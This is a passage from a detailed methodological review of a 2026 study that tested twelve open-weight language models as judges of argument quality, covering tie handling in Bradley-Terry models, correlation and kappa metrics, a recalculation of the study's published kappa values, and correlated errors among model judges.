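Ocampo and colleagues chose a simpler method, counting each tie as two comparisons, one won by each argument. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) describes both this and giving each side half a win as common approaches. The two methods can produce different estimates. If X beats Y once and ties with it once, counting the tie as half a win each gives X 1.5 wins to Y's 0.5, so the estimated odds of X beating Y are 3 to 1. Counting it as a full win each gives X two wins to Y's one, which lowers the odds to 2 to 1.

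The difference arises because the second method gives a tie twice the weight of a win. Let *p* be the probability that X beats Y. A win for X adds log *p* to the log-likelihood, and a tie adds log *p* + log(1 − *p*), the same as one win and one loss. How strongly a result constrains the estimated difference in scores depends on the curvature of its term with respect to that difference. The curvature has size *p*(1 − *p*) for a win and 2*p*(1 − *p*) for a tie. Counting a tie as half a win for each side would halve its term and make the weights equal.

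Giving a tie double weight may be justified, depending on how one thinks ties come about. In the Rao–Kupper model, the probability of a tie equals (θ² − 1) times the probability that X wins times the probability that Y wins. Apart from the constant, a tie therefore enters the likelihood as one win for each side, with probabilities adjusted for the threshold θ. As θ approaches 1, the model's estimates approach those from the method of Ocampo and colleagues. For the win and the tie between X and Y, fixing θ at 1.5 would give odds of 2.35 to 1, nearer to their answer than to the half-win answer. A rival model, which Roger Davidson proposed in 1970, treats a tie as half a win for each side when it estimates strengths, so a tie counts as one comparison rather than two.

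Newman raises a different objection to counting a tie as two opposite wins. The model assumes that comparisons are independent, but the two wins made from a tie are always opposite. Any margin of error calculated from the enlarged data would be too small. If a judge rarely declares a tie, the ranking is nearly the same however ties are counted, but if a judge often does, ties can affect the ranking more than the decided comparisons do.

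The threshold model also has weaknesses. In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) fitted it to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. With a single threshold for all pairs, the model's errors on ties exceeded 10%. They got a much better fit by letting the threshold vary with the pair, but Webis-ArgQuality-20 has only one label per pair, which leaves much less data for estimating extra thresholds.

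Another extension, originally for taste tests and home advantage in sport, accounts for position bias. Butler and Whelan describe a model that multiplies the strength of the item shown first by a constant. An estimate well above 1 would indicate that the judge favours Argument A regardless of its content. Ocampo and colleagues' formula has no such constant, so a preference for one position inflates the estimated strengths of the arguments that happened to appear there.

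### Comparing two sets of scores

Suppose a model judge has compared the same four arguments, and its choices lead to these scores:

| Argument | Human score | Model score | Human rank | Model rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.89 | 0.50 | 1 | 2 |
| X | 0.30 | 0.90 | 2 | 1 |
| Y | −0.30 | −0.20 | 3 | 3 |
| Z | −0.89 | −1.20 | 4 | 4 |

The model has swapped the top two and otherwise agrees with the human order. Five measures of the match are in common use:

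| Measure | Calculation | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson's *r* | Covariance of the scores, divided by the product of their standard deviations | 0.87 |
| Spearman's rho | Pearson's *r* calculated on the ranks | 0.80 |
| Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order minus pairs in opposite order, divided by all pairs | 0.67 |
| Mean absolute error | Average size of the difference between scores | 0.35 |
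| Root mean square error | Square root of the average squared difference | 0.39 |

Pearson's *r* measures how close the human and model scores are to a straight-line relationship, where 1 is a perfect match. Multiplying each human score by the model score beside it and adding up the products gives 1.84. The squared human scores add up to 1.76 and the squared model scores to 2.54. Both sets of scores average zero, so *r* is 1.84 / √(1.76 × 2.54), or 0.87.

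Spearman's rho ignores the distances between scores. Without tied ranks, it equals 1 − 6*S* / [*n*(*n*² − 1)], where *n* is the number of items and *S* is the sum of the squared differences in rank. W and X are each off by one place, so *S* is 2 and rho is 1 − 12/60 = 0.80. Kendall's tau is based on pairs of items. Four arguments make six pairs, and the two rankings agree on the order of every pair except W and X, so tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

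Tau is often well below rho for the same two rankings, as it is here, so a tau of 0.67 from one paper and a rho of 0.80 from another may describe equally good judges. Tau is the easiest to interpret because, when there are no tied ranks, (1 + tau)/2 is the share of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, in this case 83%. A tau of 0 means the rankings agree on half the pairs, as a random ordering would on average.

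The two error measures use the same four differences: 0.39, 0.60, 0.10 and 0.31. Their average is 0.35. The root mean square error is a little higher because squaring the differences before averaging gives more weight to the largest, 0.60.

Researchers often standardise scores before comparing them, by shifting and rescaling each set to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. After that, the root mean square error tells them nothing that Pearson's *r* has not already told them. Write *h* for an argument's standardised human score and *m* for its standardised model score. The average squared difference is

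average of (*h* − *m*)² = average of *h*² + average of *m*² − 2 × average of *hm*

The first two averages are variances, so each is 1. The last average is *r*, by definition. The mean square error is therefore 2 − 2*r*, and

root mean square error = √(2(1 − *r*))

In the example, standardising the scores raises the root mean square error from 0.39 to 0.51, the value given by √(2 × (1 − *r*)) when *r* is 0.87. For standardised scores, this error is 0 for a perfect match and √2, or about 1.41, for two unrelated sets. Because *r* determines this error, a paper that reports both provides only one piece of evidence. The mean absolute error does not follow exactly from *r*, but it never exceeds the root mean square error and usually moves with it.

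### Comparing labels

A ranking can hide disagreement about individual pairs, so researchers also compare the labels directly. Percent agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. It is easy to understand but makes no allowance for luck. Cohen's kappa does, with the formula

kappa = (*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

where *o* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected by chance. To get *e*, multiply the two raters' rates of using each label and add up the results. If a person answers "A", "B" and "Tie" for 45%, 40% and 15% of pairs, and a model does so for 60%, 35% and 5%, then *e* is 0.27 + 0.14 + 0.0075, or about 42%. An observed agreement of 55% would then give a kappa of only 0.23.

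A rater who always gives the same label has a kappa of exactly 0, provided the other rater sometimes gives a different one. Suppose a program answers "A" every time, and a person answers "A" for a share *q* of the pairs. They agree whenever the person answers "A", so *o* = *q*. The program's rate is 1 for "A" and 0 for every other label, so *e* = 1 × *q* = *q*. Kappa is then (*q* − *q*)/(1 − *q*) = 0, however common "A" is and however many labels there are. A positive value reported for such a rater is therefore not Cohen's kappa.

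Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the average difference between ratings of the same item. Expected disagreement is the average difference between ratings drawn from the whole pool, regardless of item or rater. The researcher chooses how to measure a difference. For unordered labels, any mismatch counts as 1, while for ordered scores, a 1 against a 3 counts as a larger difference than a 1 against a 2. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings.

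Alpha estimates chance agreement from everyone's pooled ratings, so it is lower when raters use the labels at different rates. Kappa instead uses each rater's own label rates to estimate chance agreement. If a person answers "A" and "B" equally often and a program always answers "A", kappa is 0 but alpha is about −0.33 in a large sample.

### Good rankings with wrong scores, and agreement without skill

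If a person scores four essays 2, 3, 2 and 3, and a model scores them 1, 2, 1 and 2, the model ranks the essays in the same order but scores each one a point lower. Pearson's *r*, Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau (with the usual correction for ties) are all 1. Percent agreement is 0 and kappa is −0.33. Alpha is −0.40 if all mismatches count equally, and 0.125 if it uses squared differences, which penalize small mismatches less than large ones.

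Pairwise comparisons can't show whether a judge is too harsh or too generous. They record only which text the judge considers better, so a harsh judge and a generous one can produce identical labels and Bradley–Terry scores.

Common labels cause the opposite problem. Suppose a person calls 90 out of 100 texts adequate, and a program picks 90 at random to call adequate. They will agree on about 82 texts, 81 that both call adequate and one that both reject. Kappa will be close to 0 because this is the agreement expected by chance.

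Bedemariam, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) report a real case of high percent agreement with moderate kappa in *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges of Unstructured Textual Data*. They had a Claude model condense more than 13,000 workplace survey comments into 70 summaries. People and five models then rated, from 1 to 3, how well each theme's name, description and sample quotation fitted together. The table shows how closely each model's ratings matched the people's. The chance column, which is not in the paper, follows from the kappa formula: *e* = (*o* − kappa)/(1 − kappa).

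| Model judge | Percent agreement | Agreement expected by chance | Cohen's kappa | Spearman's rho | Alpha for ordered scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 79% | 64% | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | 66% | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Titan Express | 78% | 66% | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 76% | 57% | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Nova Pro | 76% | 64% | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

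About 64% agreement would be expected from the raters' label rates alone, so 79% agreement is less impressive than it sounds. The best judge also differs depending on whether agreement is measured by percentage or by kappa. Claude Sonnet 3.5 ties for the lowest percent agreement but has the highest kappa, because less of its agreement is expected by chance.

Bedemariam and colleagues note that rho is usually higher than kappa, and infer that the models rank items much as people do even when the exact ratings differ. They also describe cases in which a model rated a theme "completely aligned" and people noticed a flaw. The gap between rho and kappa probably comes more from near misses than from generous scoring, since kappa treats a 2 against a 3 as a complete disagreement. Both observations could fit judges that rank well but score too generously, but consistent generosity would lower alpha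 and leave rho unchanged, and the last column of the table shows that the two are almost equal for every judge.

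## How closely did twelve open-weight models match the human rankings?

The best of the twelve models, Llama-70B, matched the crowdworkers' rankings moderately well, with a Spearman correlation of 0.477 when its prompt included three solved examples. Its Kendall's tau was 0.327, which means it put about 66% of argument pairs in the same order as the crowdworkers did, compared with 50% for guessing. The two weakest models had correlations of about zero or slightly below. Ocampo and colleagues published these results in May 2026, but nearly all the models they tested date from 2024 or early 2025, so the results are a poor guide to how well the newest open-weight models would do.

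### From labels to correlations

Ocampo and colleagues ran every model three times on the crowdworkers' 13,952 pairs for each prompt and dimension. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to 1, citing earlier work that found no significant difference in performance between 0 and 1. They used the label that at least two of the three runs gave, and recorded a tie if all three labels differed.

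The majority vote removes some random errors, but it can't remove a consistent bias toward the first or second argument, because all three runs used the same pairings. To correct that bias, a researcher would have to swap the two arguments and ask again.

Ocampo and colleagues then fitted the Bradley–Terry model to each model's labels and compared the resulting scores with those from the crowdworkers' labels. The table gives Spearman's rho for each prompt, averaged over the three dimensions, and Kendall's tau for each model's best prompt. "Checklist" is the prompt they call chain-of-thought.

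| Model | Rho, zero-shot | Rho, few-shot | Rho, checklist | Best tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.232 | 0.082 | 0.213 | 0.156 |
| Llama-8B | 0.263 | 0.155 | 0.056 | 0.176 |
| Olmo2-7B | −0.032 | −0.103 | −0.003 | −0.002 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.326 | 0.359 | 0.201 | 0.244 |
| Command-R-7B | 0.363 | 0.302 | 0.344 | 0.247 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.172 | 0.246 | 0.084 | 0.166 |
| Mistral-22B | −0.094 | −0.053 | −0.084 | −0.035 |
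| Olmo2-32B | 0.377 | 0.295 | 0.380 | 0.258 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.227 | 0.273 | 0.217 | 0.185 |
| Llama-70B | 0.441 | 0.477 | 0.465 | 0.327 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.466 | 0.459 | 0.443 | 0.319 |
| Command-R-104B | 0.362 | 0.381 | 0.357 | 0.260 |

Two simple baselines help in interpreting these correlations. Labels chosen at random should give a correlation of about 0. A program that always picks the first argument ("A") gets about 0.12. Its scores depend only on how often each argument appeared first, so the arguments that people preferred must have appeared first a little more often than the rest. That could be an accident of how the pairs were arranged, or the crowdworkers may have slightly favoured the first text.

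The always-"A" baseline also explains the negative correlations. Swapping every winner and loser reverses all the Bradley–Terry scores, so a program that always answered "B" would get about −0.12. Mistral-22B with the zero-shot prompt and Olmo2-7B with the few-shot prompt both answered "B" about nine times in ten, and their correlations were −0.094 and −0.103. Ocampo and colleagues attribute the negative values to models that hardly discriminate between arguments, but that alone would produce correlations near zero. The values are negative because the models favoured "B", not because they preferred bad arguments to good ones. By the same reasoning, the larger models' leaning towards "A" harms their correlations less on this dataset than a leaning towards "B" would.

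### How good is a correlation of 0.48?

Noise in the human labels accounts for only a small part of the shortfall. The published ranking probably has a correlation of 0.82 to 0.92 with the ranking that a much larger set of comparisons would give. If the noise in the crowdworkers' labels is unrelated to the model's mistakes, dividing Llama-70B's Pearson correlation of 0.473 by these figures gives an estimate of its correlation with that better ranking. The estimate is 0.51 to 0.58, still well below 1.

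Word count correlates at 0.63 to 0.65 with the human scores of Gienapp and colleagues, so ranking arguments by word count would have matched the crowdworkers more closely than any of the twelve models did. The two sets of human scores differ slightly because the two teams treated ties differently, but they come from the same labels, and the gap between word count and the models is large.

Word count is still a bad way to judge an argument, and it works much less well on texts of more than 100 words, though the models' correlations might fall on those texts too. But it should be a standard baseline in studies like this one, because it is easy to compute and a model that can't beat it adds little if the aim is to reproduce the crowd's ranking. It would also help to know how strongly each model's scores correlate with length. Llama-70B may give length less weight than the crowdworkers did, which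 could be an advantage.

Small differences near the top of the table are weak evidence that one model matches the human rankings better than another. The spreads that Ocampo and colleagues report beside their averages are standard deviations across the three dimensions, so they don't show how much the results depend on which arguments were in the dataset. A standard formula for comparing two correlations with the same human scores gives a rough estimate of that uncertainty. For few-shot Llama-70B and zero-shot Qwen2.5-72B, the 95% margin on the difference in Pearson's *r* is about 0.03, while the actual difference is 0.01. The differences between few-shot Llama-70B and the same model with the checklist, and between few-shot Llama-70B and few-shot Qwen2.5-72B, are also within their 95% margins.

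Zero-shot Llama-70B and Qwen2.5-72B with the checklist fall just outside the margin. But the formula treats the 1,271 arguments as independent, and arguments on the same topic probably aren't, so the true margins are likely wider. Picking the best of 36 combinations of model and prompt on the same data also slightly inflates the top score. It seems safest to treat Llama-70B and Qwen2.5-72B as tied, whatever the prompt. The other ten models trail few-shot Llama-70B by at least 0.07, which is more than the formula's margin of about 0.04 for the closest of them.

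### Size and family

Larger models usually did better. With the zero-shot prompt, the three large models had an average rho of 0.42, compared with 0.23 for the five small ones. The medium group averaged only 0.17, but would have averaged 0.26 without Mistral-22B.

Comparing models within a family removes some of the differences other than size. Qwen2.5 gives the cleanest comparison because both sizes belong to the same release. Its zero-shot rho rose from 0.326 at 7 billion parameters to 0.466 at 72 billion. Llama's rose by a similar amount, from 0.263 to 0.441, but the small model is Llama 3.1 and the large one is Llama 3.3, so better training could explain some of the gain. Olmo2's rose from about zero at 7 billion parameters to 0.377 at 32 billion.

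Command-R did not improve with size. Its two models scored 0.363 and 0.362 with the zero-shot prompt, although the larger has more than ten times as many parameters. The smaller model dates from December 2024 and the larger from August 2024, so newer training may have made up for the difference in size. Command-R-7B also beat Mixtral-8x22B, the model with the most parameters in the study, with every prompt. Among small models, the choice of family matters about as much as size does elsewhere in the table. Someone who can afford only one graphics processor would lose little by choosing Command-R-7B over most of the bigger models, but would lose a lot by choosing Olmo2-7B.

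Mistral-7B beat Mistral-22B with all three prompts, probably because the two models failed in different ways. With the zero-shot prompt, Mistral-7B mostly answered "Tie", while Mistral-22B nearly always answered "B". A tie pulls two arguments' scores together, which loses information but adds no false winner. A choice based on position pushes the scores apart for no good reason. The few winners that Mistral-7B did name could therefore still shape its ranking. (Agreement on individual labels puts these two models in the opposite order.)

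Newer open-weight models may well do better. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the Decider, a judge that the company Perplexity built from the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B and released in October 2026. In 27 comparisons of accuracy with three fast, lower-priced models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, it was significantly worse in only 5. The tasks included marking essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies against a rubric. This is only indirect evidence that the correlations in the table would now be higher, because ranking debate arguments is a different task and the Decider was specially trained to judge.

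### What the prompts tested

No prompt was best for every model. Adding examples to the prompt (few-shot prompting) raised the rank correlation for six models and lowered it for the other six. Among the four medium-sized models, it lowered the correlation only for Olmo2-32B, although Ocampo and colleagues describe few-shot prompting as generally harmful for models of that size. The losses were greater among small models, where only Qwen2.5-7B gained. Mistral-7B fell from 0.232 to 0.082 and Llama-8B from 0.263 to 0.155.

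The checklist lowered the correlation for eight of the twelve models. It fell most for Llama-8B (from 0.263 to 0.056) and Qwen2.5-7B (from 0.326 to 0.201). The other four models gained less than 0.03, and the correlations for two of them, Olmo2-7B and Mistral-22B, stayed at or below zero.

The checklist prompt leaves no room for written reasoning, so its results don't show whether reasoning helps. Ocampo and colleagues also used structured output, meaning the software running the model restricted its answer to the three permitted labels. Up to five extra questions with definitions may have distracted the small models.

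The zero-shot prompt has the opposite problem, because it neither defines the dimensions nor gives examples. The crowdworkers saw examples from other topics, which illustrated the standard without revealing anything about the arguments they had to judge.

None of the three prompts names the topic of the debate. This matters most for dialectical quality, which depends on whether an argument helps to settle a particular dispute. A model can usually infer the topic from two arguments about abortion or plastic bottles, but it will have more trouble with short replies to earlier posts, which are common on debate websites. Without the topic, the model also can't judge whether a fluent argument is relevant. Some of the disagreement with the crowdworkers may therefore come from missing information, and a fairer test would add a line to each prompt stating the topic.

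The few-shot prompt helps the model by showing it human judgements of arguments that also appear in the test. Its three examples come from the crowdworkers' labels for the same topic as the pair being judged. Ocampo and colleagues picked clear cases, so the examples probably include some of the best and worst arguments on that topic. An average topic has about 700 comparisons, and each argument appears in about 22 of them. If the three examples contain six different arguments, up to a fifth of the topic's comparisons involve an argument that the prompt has already labelled as stronger than, weaker than or equal to another.

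This could explain part of Llama-70B's small gain from examples, from 0.441 to 0.477. It also makes the few-shot results less applicable to new topics, which would have no human labels to draw examples from. The zero-shot results are a better guide for new topics, and Qwen2.5-72B has the highest, at 0.466.

A small inconsistency may also have affected the few-shot results. The printed prompt gives the answer to its last example as "tie", but the software accepted only the spelling "Tie". A model that tried to copy the example exactly could not have done so, and might have named a winner instead. Rerunning the prompt with matching spelling would show whether this mattered.

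Training data could also have helped the models. The download page for the human labels, *Webis Argument Quality Corpus 2020 (Webis-ArgQuality-20)* (2020), went online on 1 May 2020, years before developers trained any of these models. A model that had memorised the labels should have scored far higher than 0.48, so the models probably did not memorise them wholesale. Many may still have seen the arguments themselves, which came from public debate websites.

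### Logic, rhetoric and dialectic

The best configuration did equally well on all three dimensions. These are the correlations for few-shot Llama-70B:

| Dimension | Pearson's *r* | Spearman's rho | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical | 0.474 | 0.479 | 0.329 |
| Rhetorical | 0.476 | 0.488 | 0.333 |
| Dialectical | 0.469 | 0.464 | 0.318 |

Ocampo and colleagues conclude that no dimension was harder to judge than the others. However, the model may not have judged the three dimensions separately, since one general impression of quality could produce similar figures.

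For some weaker configurations, rho varied much more across the three dimensions, so their averages don't describe the individual results well. Ocampo and colleagues name few-shot Mixtral-8x7B and few-shot Command-R-7B, each with a standard deviation of about 0.15 across dimensions. Few-shot Mistral-7B (0.18) and Qwen2.5-7B with the checklist (0.16) varied even more. The examples in the prompt probably caused Mistral-7B's variation. With them, it answered "B" for 95% of pairs on logic and "A" for 85% on rhetoric, which looks more like a response to the prompt's format than a judgment of the arguments.

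### Do the models share a view or a mistake?

Ocampo and colleagues also compared every configuration with few-shot Llama-70B. The large models agreed with one another far more than with people. Zero-shot Qwen2.5-72B had a rho of 0.824 with Llama-70B and 0.466 with the crowdworkers. For Olmo2-32B with the checklist, the figures were 0.673 and 0.380. The small model closest to Llama-70B came from a different family. Qwen2.5-7B had a rho of 0.640 with it, compared with 0.497 for Llama-8B.

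Ocampo and colleagues take an optimistic view of these results. Some models agree with Llama-70B, while others agree with it less but still agree with people to some extent. They suggest that the models may interpret the dimensions in different but potentially accurate ways, so combining diverse models might work better than using Llama-70B alone.

The published correlations allow a rough check of that suggestion. If two sets of standardised scores correlate with the human scores at *r*₁ and *r*₂, and with each other at *r*₁₂, their average correlates with the human scores at

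(*r*₁ + *r*₂) / √(2 + 2*r*₁₂)

A high *r*₁₂ makes the result smaller, because a second judge adds little if its scores are similar to the first's. The table shows the results for few-shot Llama-70B (*r*₁ = 0.473) paired with each of four possible second judges, using Pearson correlations averaged over the dimensions.

| Partner | Correlation with people | Correlation with Llama-70B | Expected correlation of the average with people |
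|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, zero-shot | 0.463 | 0.829 | 0.489 |
| Olmo2-32B, zero-shot | 0.402 | 0.666 | 0.479 |
| Command-R-7B, zero-shot | 0.370 | 0.453 | 0.495 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, few-shot | 0.354 | 0.615 | 0.460 |

Command-R-7B is the best evidence that models can complement each other as judges. On its own, it matches the human rankings much less closely than Qwen2.5-72B does, but averaging it with Llama-70B would work at least as well because its judgments are less similar to Llama-70B's. Qwen2.5-7B matches the human rankings nearly as well as Command-R-7B does, yet averaging it with Llama-70B would give a worse result than Llama-70B alone. Even the best of these pairs would improve on Llama-70B by only about 0.02.

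Llama-70B and Qwen2.5-72B correlate with each other at 0.83, which is more than their shared agreement with the crowdworkers' ranking can explain. If that agreement were all they had in common, their correlation would be about 0.473 × 0.463, or 0.22. Allowing for noise in the human ranking raises this only to between 0.26 and 0.33. The two models must therefore share something systematic that the crowdworkers' ranking lacks.

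That could be a shared error, such as a bias towards confident or formal prose, or both models' bias towards "A". It could also be a reasonable difference in standards, since the models and the crowdworkers answered differently worded questions. Or the models may have detected flaws in reasoning that people working quickly for a few cents missed.

Rao and Callison-Burch found the same pattern when they compared three language models and a classifier called Jev on seven sets of texts that people had rated on ordered scales. On every set, the four judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. Average agreement, measured by a kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, ranged from 0.38 to 0.70 between judges and from 0.18 to 0.53 between judges and people. They point out that noisy labels could cause this, as could harsher marking by the judges than by the human raters.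 Harshness can't explain the results for Llama-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, because those results come from pairwise comparisons, which don't measure it.

Shared error is easier to establish when questions have reference answers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked five small open-weight models which of two chatbot answers was better, on 1,133 pairs with trusted labels. Three of the five were the same versions of Llama-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B that Ocampo and colleagues used. Each model judged with two prompts, giving ten judges. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.206. By the usual formula, ten such judges provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206)).

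The effect of model family was inconsistent there too. Judges built on the same model shared fewer errors than judges built on different models on one dataset, but more on another. Differences in ability had a clearer effect. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of only 0.07 between leading closed models and small open-weight ones, compared with about 0.4 among the closed models. This fits Command-R-7B, a weaker judge that is still useful because it makes different mistakes.

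*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports even stronger dependence among its nine model judges, which were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine gave the wrong label on 51 items (5.1%), when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Over half of these shared mistakes involved wrongly choosing "contradiction", so the judges shared a bias as well as difficulties.

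Given these findings, Llama-70B and Qwen2.5-72B may plausibly agree because they make the same errors, which is a reason not to treat agreement with Llama-70B as a sign of quality. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model grading other models' answers gives too much credit to models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same provider or family, because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given too. A weak argument judge that shares Llama-70B's mistakes would likewise look better than it should when measured by its agreement with Llama-70B.

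The analogy is limited because a wrong label on a factual question is an error, whereas a model that disagrees with one crowdworker about an argument may be right. Researchers could test this by showing several new people each pair on which Llama-70B and Qwen2.5-72B both disagree with the crowdworker, in both orders. If most of these people side with the original crowdworker, the two models share a mistake. If most side with the models, the original label was probably noise, and the correlations in this study understate how well the models judge.

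## What do that study's agreement, error and stability figures show?

Few-shot Llama-70B agreed with the crowdworkers' individual labels much less than Ocampo and colleagues report. They give a Cohen's kappa of 0.493 and call it moderate, but the kappa calculated from their own agreement rates and label counts is about 0.19. Their error figures add no evidence beyond the correlations between rankings. They also found that most models rarely changed their answers from run to run, but this may be due more to a software setting than to the models.

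### Recalculating Cohen's kappa

On logical quality, Llama-70B gave the crowdworker's label for 53.0% of pairs. The products of the two raters' label rates add up to the agreement expected by chance:

| Label | Crowdworkers | Llama-70B, few-shot | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4460 | 0.6474 | 0.2887 |
| B | 0.4099 | 0.3142 | 0.1288 |
| Tie | 0.1441 | 0.0383 | 0.0055 |
| Total | | | 0.4230 |

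Kappa is then (0.530 − 0.423) / (1 − 0.423) = 0.107 / 0.577, or about 0.19. The same steps give similar results for the other two dimensions. The paper does not include these recalculated values.

| Dimension | Observed agreement | Agreement expected by chance | Recalculated kappa | Published kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical | 0.530 | 0.423 | 0.19 | 0.493 |
| Rhetorical | 0.528 | 0.411 | 0.20 | 0.493 |
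| Dialectical | 0.530 | 0.420 | 0.19 | 0.494 |

The published value on logic can be right only if chance agreement is about 0.07, but even two raters who picked among the three labels at random would agree a third of the time.

The paper's baselines have the same problem. A program that always answers "A" gets a kappa of 0.41 to 0.44, and one that answers at random gets about 0.29. Neither program reads the arguments, so both values should be about 0.

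The published percentages may also be slightly wrong. On logic, the crowdworkers answered "A" 44.60% of the time, so a program that always answers "A" must agree with them 44.60% of the time, but the paper reports 48.28%. The recalculated kappas are therefore approximate, and probably a little too high.

### A possible cause

One hypothesis that fits all of these figures is that the code replaced each "A" or "B" with the winning argument's ID number before it calculated agreement. Each ID would then count as a separate label in the kappa calculation, and with so many labels the expected agreement would be very low. Observed agreement would rise a little, because according to Webis's documentation an ID is unique only within its discussion, so two arguments from different discussions can share one. Two raters who chose opposite winners in such a pair would seem to agree.

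For shared IDs to explain the always-"A" program's extra agreement on logic, about 9% of pairs would need to share an ID. The program gained 3.68 percentage points, and the crowdworkers answered "B" for 40.99% of pairs (0.09 × 40.99 = 3.7). If two winners picked at random also share an ID about 9% of the time, chance agreement for this program is 0.09 × 0.856 = 0.077, where 0.856 is the share of pairs that the crowdworkers did not call a tie. Kappa is then (0.483 − 0.077) / (1 − 0.077) = 0.44, which is within the published range.

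The same 9% also comes close to the other published values:

| Judge | Published kappa | Kappa predicted if the code compared IDs |
|---|---|---|
| Always "A" | 0.41 to 0.44 | 0.41 to 0.44 |
| Random, each label equally often | About 0.29 | 0.28 to 0.29 |
| Llama-70B, few-shot | 0.49 | 0.49 |

If this is what happened, Llama-70B's true agreement with the crowdworkers is about 50% rather than 53%, and its kappa is 0.13 to 0.15 rather than the 0.493 that Ocampo and colleagues kept in their revised paper. They have released their code and the models' labels, so other researchers can check this. The correlations between rankings don't use kappa, so the error wouldn't affect them unless the ranking code also mixed up arguments that share an ID.

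A kappa between 0.13 and 0.20 is low, but the model's errors may not explain all of the disagreement, since the kappa between two crowdworkers is unknown. Rankings can still correlate moderately when kappa is low, because they average out some of the errors in single labels.

The published kappas between models are also too high. The paper reports 0.741 between few-shot Llama-70B and zero-shot Qwen2.5-72B, but the method above gives about 0.55. The two models still agree with each other far more than Llama-70B agrees with people.

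### Why Olmo2-7B seemed to agree with people

With the few-shot prompt, Olmo2-7B has a published kappa of 0.401, not far below Llama-70B's 0.493, but its ranking has a correlation of −0.103 with the crowdworkers' ranking. Both results are possible because Olmo2-7B answered "B" for 86% to 94% of pairs and the crowdworkers answered "B" for about 41%, so it often agreed with them without distinguishing good arguments from bad ones. If the code did compare IDs, a program that always answered "B" would also have got a published kappa of about 0.40.

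The faulty kappa also made the worse prompt look better for both models. Adding examples to the prompt raised the published kappa from 0.162 to 0.332 for Mistral-7B and from 0.373 to 0.424 for Llama-8B, but both models' rankings then matched the crowdworkers' less closely. The examples made both models answer "Tie" less often. Because crowdworkers seldom chose "Tie", even naming a winner at random matches them more often than answering "Tie" does.

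### What the error figures add

Ocampo and colleagues also report the root mean square error between the models' scores and the human scores. For standardised scores, this error equals √(2 × (1 − *r*)), where *r* is Pearson's correlation. The formula reproduces the published errors of 1.027 for few-shot Llama-70B (*r* = 0.473) and 1.036 for zero-shot Qwen2.5-72B (*r* = 0.463). The match suggests that the team standardised the scores and calculated the error correctly. Because the error follows directly from *r*, it adds no further evidence that the models judge well.

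Llama-70B's error of 1.027 is slightly worse than it would get by giving every argument the average human score. Because the human scores have a standard deviation of 1, that approach would produce an error of exactly 1. Any standardised set of scores has an error above 1 when *r* is below 0.5, because the scores are spread too widely for how accurate they are.

Shrinking Llama-70B's scores towards the average would solve this without changing its ranking of the arguments. Multiplying each score by 0.473 would lower the error to √(1 − 0.473²), or 0.88. Since the error can change while the ranking stays the same, the correlation is more useful for judging a ranking.

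The mean absolute error is 0.811. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a difference of that size would move an argument from the middle of the ranking to about the top or bottom fifth. This measure adds little to the root mean square error of 1.027, since bell-shaped differences with that error would have a mean absolute error of about 0.82.

### Too many ties or too few

Many of the models used the three labels at very different rates than the crowdworkers did. The table shows each label's lowest and highest share across the three dimensions, using the majority label from the three runs.

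| Judge | A | B | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 42–45% | 41% | 14–18% |
| Llama-70B, few-shot | 52–65% | 31–47% | 1–4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, zero-shot | 55–59% | 33–37% | 4–12% |
| Command-R-104B, checklist | 72–84% | 10–14% | 6–18% |
| Olmo2-32B, zero-shot | 41–47% | 27–36% | 19–32% |
| Mistral-22B, zero-shot | 2–3% | 89–92% | 5–9% |
| Olmo2-7B, few-shot | 5–12% | 86–94% | 1–2% |
| Mistral-7B, checklist | 3–15% | 5–11% | 74–92% |

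With the checklist prompt, Mistral-7B answered "Tie" for 92% of pairs on logic and named a winner for 7.9%. Crowdworkers called only 14.4% of the pairs ties, so Mistral-7B could have agreed with them on at most about 22% of pairs.

Mistral-22B ranked the arguments less well than Mistral-7B, but its labels matched the crowdworkers' more often. This also results from which labels each model tends to choose, since always answering "B" matches the crowdworkers on about 41% of pairs, compared with only 14% to 18% for always answering "Tie".

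Llama-70B, unlike Mistral-7B, rarely labelled pairs as ties. On rhetoric it did so for 0.6% of pairs, compared with 17.6% for the crowdworkers, so at least 17% of its rhetoric labels had to disagree with theirs. Leaving out every pair that either of them labelled a tie shows better how well it picks winners. If Llama-70B's ties coincided with the crowdworkers' no more often than chance, the two chose the same winner in roughly 60% to 64% of the remaining pairs, compared with about half for random choices. The lower figure allows for the possible confusion of IDs.

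The prompts could explain some of this difference, because they offered "Tie" as an answer without specifying how close two arguments should be to count as tied. A model that answers "Tie" only when two arguments are exactly equal will rarely do so, while one that uses it to express uncertainty may do so constantly.

### Position bias

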